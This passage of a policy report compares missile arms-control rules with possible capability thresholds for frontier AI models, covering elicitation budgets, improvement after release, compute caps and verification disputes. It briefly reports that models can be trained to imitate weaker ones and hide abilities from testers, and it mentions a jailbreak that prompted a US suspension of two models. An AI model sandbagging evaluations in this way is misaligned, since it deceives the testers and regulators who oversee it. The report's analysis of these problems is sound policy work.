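| Best result with tools a competent team could build | At release | Nobody for certain until July | Yes, for up to six months |

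The MTCR largely avoids unknowing breaches because a government applies it before a sale, using the information it has then. If the missile later flies farther than the licensing officers calculated, the government has not broken its promise. An AI rule that binds a developer for as long as people use its model needs similar protection. It could treat the model as over the threshold from January, but start the developer's obligations only when the developer learned of the higher score or should have expected it. If the model's score was still rising when the auditor's token budget ran out, the developer had good reason to expect a higher one.

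*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a similar choice about when signatories should relax such an agreement. Conditions that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate guides to the danger. Finke ranks accuracy first, national sovereignty second and verifiability third, assuming that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less frightened governments would probably care more about verifiability and prefer the fixed procedure.

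Published work comparing AI agreements with arms control does not appear to relate AI test scores to tested and achievable missile range, so that analogy is this report's own. The closest work, *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), argues that the INF Treaty worked because each side could tell the other's missile systems apart by their capabilities, including range. It proposes that states inspect each other's AI models through structured evaluations, but does not consider which of several scores should count.

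### Whether anything limits elicitation as fuel limits range

The simplified rocket that illustrated the MTCR rule would fly about 669 km with no payload. No choice of payload or trajectory would take it farther, so an inspector who has measured the rocket can rule out a longer range.

Nobody has found a comparable ceiling for AI models. AISI compared seven models on two simulated networks and found that performance did not plateau as they got more computing time. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 percent and required no special skill from the operator.

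AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends reporting a model's capability as a curve of score against budget. This resembles a missile's payload-range curve, except that the missile's curve ends at zero payload. If a model's score is still rising when the test stops, the last point is only a lower bound on its capability. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the leading models could complete cyber tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens increased that task length to about 14 hours at the same success rate.

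The cost of tokens limits what an agent can do, but only weakly. AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for a week's work. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy network cost roughly $2.30 per million tokens. At that price a billion tokens cost about $2,300, which many criminal groups could afford. Prices are also falling, so the same budget buys longer tasks each year, as if the propellant in missiles a buyer already owned grew more powerful every year.

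Better testing reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends looking for the best an AI agent can do, because abilities that appear only under favourable conditions may soon be widespread. This takes fewer attempts than measuring average performance, which makes it practical for people to step in when something irrelevant, such as a CAPTCHA, blocks the agent. The paper calls the result an upper bound, but another team might still get a better result.

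The evaluator's own abilities also matter. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that passing a test shows only that a model is somewhere above the evaluator's level. A pass from an evaluator too crude for the task looks the same as a pass from a good one. This is a larger problem for work that people or other models must grade than for hacking tasks.

The same paper cites a finding by van der Weij and colleagues that developers can train a model to imitate the abilities of a weaker one. Fitting a missile with a smaller fuel tank shortens its actual range, but a model trained to score badly may keep the ability being tested. Testers have no established way to measure this hidden ability.

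In some fields, though, scores stop rising, as they did on HealthBench's medical questions. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more computing time still lets a model solve harder tasks. A flat curve would be the closest equivalent to a missile's empty fuel tank, but it would show a limit only for the tools used in the test. McFadyen and colleagues warn that the HealthBench plateau might reflect the limits of the models' knowledge, a grader that could not recognise better answers, or an unsuitable scaffold.

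### Improvement after release

Iraq had to cut up some of its Scuds to make others fly much farther. The hypothetical AI model gained 14 points in six months through other people's work, without any change to the model itself. If it gained a steady 2.3 points or so a month, the best available score passed 50 percent about 26 days after release. An auditor who retested the model every month with the latest tools would have noticed within a week of that date, while quarterly tests would have caught it about two months late.

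A safety margin can cover the time between tests. If the best available score rises by r points a month and the tests are T months apart, the margin has to be at least

m = r × T

With quarterly tests, this comes to 7 points, so the rule would apply to any model that scored at least 43 percent under the agreed procedure. It would have covered this model in January, but it would also cover a model that scored 44 percent and never improved.

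Retesting also requires an up-to-date procedure. According to AISI, larger token budgets rarely changed the results of its cyber tests until late 2025. Since November 2025, it has found that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. An agreement signed in mid-2025 with a fixed token budget would have needed revision within months.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recommends short, revisable rounds of joint testing to prepare for limits on AI, and contrasts them with the two decades scientists spent developing the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban. Short, revisable rounds would also suit the test procedure itself, although each revision would give the parties another chance to disagree.

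A company that keeps its model on its own servers can act on a bad result faster than an exporter could recover missiles it had sold. In June 2026, a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company switched both off for all customers. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government lifted the directive on 30 June, after its researchers had tested the models' safeguards.

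Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that weights can become public without the developer's consent, as when Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto an internet forum. A later test might still warn defenders, but it would not let a regulator withdraw the model, so the margin would have to cover the whole time people might use it. If scores rose 2.3 points a month, two years of use would require a margin of 56 points, which is more than the threshold, so no model could qualify for release. Gains would probably slow well before then, but a model with published weights still needs a much larger margin than one the company can switch off.

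In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues suggest limiting what people may do with existing models. Their draft treaty would ban further training that uses more than 10²³ computing operations on these models. They consider it impossible to stop people from using published weights, but possible to stop them from making large modifications. This limit would not have prevented the hypothetical model's rise to 62 percent, which required no training.

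Riegler and colleagues would give the duty of assessing a system to whoever controls it, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do. This is often the builder of the software around the model, a role that current regulation does not clearly cover. In the example, the people who wrote the new tools would have had to test them with the model before July. This seems fairer than holding the developer responsible for six months of other people's progress. But it works only if the authorities can identify the toolmakers, who can easily post a free tool anonymously.

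### One range but many capabilities

A missile has one range for a given payload and flight path, but a model might score 62 percent on hacking and 10 percent on biology, and neither score measures both abilities. Companies therefore set separate thresholds for different dangers, usually in words rather than numbers. Stelling and colleagues found that only one of Anthropic's thresholds, the one for AI research, was quantitative, and the policy did not specify how the company would measure it.

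A rule can handle several measures at once. The MTCR already combines payload and range, and an AI rule could cover any model that crosses at least one of several thresholds. Dangerous abilities that nobody thought to list are harder to deal with. Missile rules avoid this problem because missiles don't develop new kinds of ability, but a general-purpose model may be good at something its developer never tested.

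In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) raise the more basic objection that the threats from AI depend "far less on the model itself than on its user", along with the information it can access and the decisions it may shape. If so, even a perfect measurement of capability would be a poor guide to danger. The objection is strongest for their main subject, nuclear and biological weapons, where an AI system might cause harm by influencing an official's judgement during a crisis. It is weaker for hacking, because the user's skill matters less if a model can break into a hardened network unaided.

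Some proposals return to a single number, the computing power used in training. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Their proposed treaty would therefore ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². They cite a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons as a precedent for numerical limits.

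Computing power is a little like the mass of propellant in a missile. Inspectors can measure both, but performance also depends on the design, and AI designs improve quickly. The proposed cap is a third of the computing power the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing power needed to reach a given level on an image-recognition test halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. If the same rate applied to language models, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 within the cap after about 14 months.

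In the conference version of their proposal, Scher and colleagues accept that models trained at a fixed limit would become more capable over time, so they would also restrict research into better training methods and let the parties change the limits. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), provides for conferences at least once a year to consider such changes. It lets states regulate by benchmark scores or dangerous capabilities under their own laws, but does not base the treaty's limits on those measures.

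Daley describes a training-compute threshold as "a feasible warning indicator, not capability itself", because a model can gain new abilities by using more computing time after training. The hypothetical model's training compute was the same in July as in January, so such a threshold would not have reflected its improvement.

### How much vagueness an agreement can bear

Under a ban, the difference between 48 and 62 percent determines whether a party is cheating. A dispute over it could destroy the agreement, as the 9M729 dispute helped destroy the INF Treaty. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that successful arms control needs clear lines between what is permitted and what is not.

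Clear rules can be complicated. Lamberth and Scharre observe that the United States and the Soviet Union concluded several treaties with complicated rules, partly because only two parties had to agree and the limits applied in peacetime. A ban on AI models above a threshold could therefore include a long, detailed test procedure if both sides would get the same result from it.

Export rules can work with less precision, because each government decides on its own country's sales and can correct its interpretation of the rules in the next case. According to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, some states are already stricter than others about when software counts as "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item. The MTCR has lasted since 1987 despite such differences, and Lamberth and Scharre list it among the successful agreements that are not legally binding.

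The American suspension of the two Anthropic models shows that a government can impose strict controls without a settled measure of capability. Tech Policy Press asked at the time whether the export was the weights, the act of running the model or the capability itself. The evidence of danger was also disputed. Anthropic understood that the suspension was prompted by a jailbreak that essentially asked a model to read some code and fix its flaws, and said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Riegler and colleagues point out that there was no shared way to measure how much ability the jailbreak had added.

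Washington still imposed the restriction and lifted it within weeks because it needed nobody else's agreement. If two rival governments had the same disagreement about a treaty, they would have no one to settle it. Anthropic has since proposed a jailbreak severity scale that gives a score of zero if a public tool can produce an equivalent result with similar effort. A treaty could use a similar comparison, but the zero point would move whenever someone released a better public tool.

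SIPRI notes that export controls generally exempt software in the public domain. They may therefore not cover AI models with published weights, even though nobody can recall the weights once they are released. Governments can still restrict models that companies keep on their own servers.

### What arms-control writers would measure instead

Lamberth and Scharre doubt that inspecting software would be enough, because a state could change the software after the inspectors left. Continuous monitoring might solve this, but it would be intrusive, and an innocent update just before a conflict could look like a violation. They suggest that states instead limit features of a weapon that are easier to see and harder to change, such as its size or payload. For example, states worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, however intelligent. They point out that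 Cold War treaties similarly restricted whole classes of missiles, because banning only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to verify.

This works for AI inside a weapon but not for a general-purpose model, which has no size or payload for a satellite to observe. The closest substitute is the hardware, and Lamberth and Scharre think states could control advanced chips. They warn, however, that running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it.

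Daley would also start with hardware, but argues that evidence alone can't determine how much verification is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could say how often an earthquake might resemble a test, but not how much of the remaining risk a government should accept. Similarly, AI testers may find that better tools usually add 14 points in six months, but governments have to decide how often they will accept a safety margin being wrong.

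He also warns that verification can undermine itself. States that fear espionage restrict what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access. A best-achievable rule for AI would be especially vulnerable to this, because a critic can always imagine a better tool that nobody has tried.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole approach, calling it a category error to apply methods for counting and capping weapons to a general-purpose technology. The same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. They say an AI model largely wrote the section containing this argument and that they edited it, but their own conclusion is equally firm. They expect China to cheat and want the United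 States to deny it advanced chips and other inputs.

Their example is a good argument against trying to verify how people use a model, but a weaker one against a capability threshold, which depends on whether the model can run the phishing campaign. Their alternative also needs a measurement rule. Officials who restrict advanced chips have to define "advanced" and decide whether to judge a chip by its advertised speed or by what a buyer could achieve by linking thousands together.
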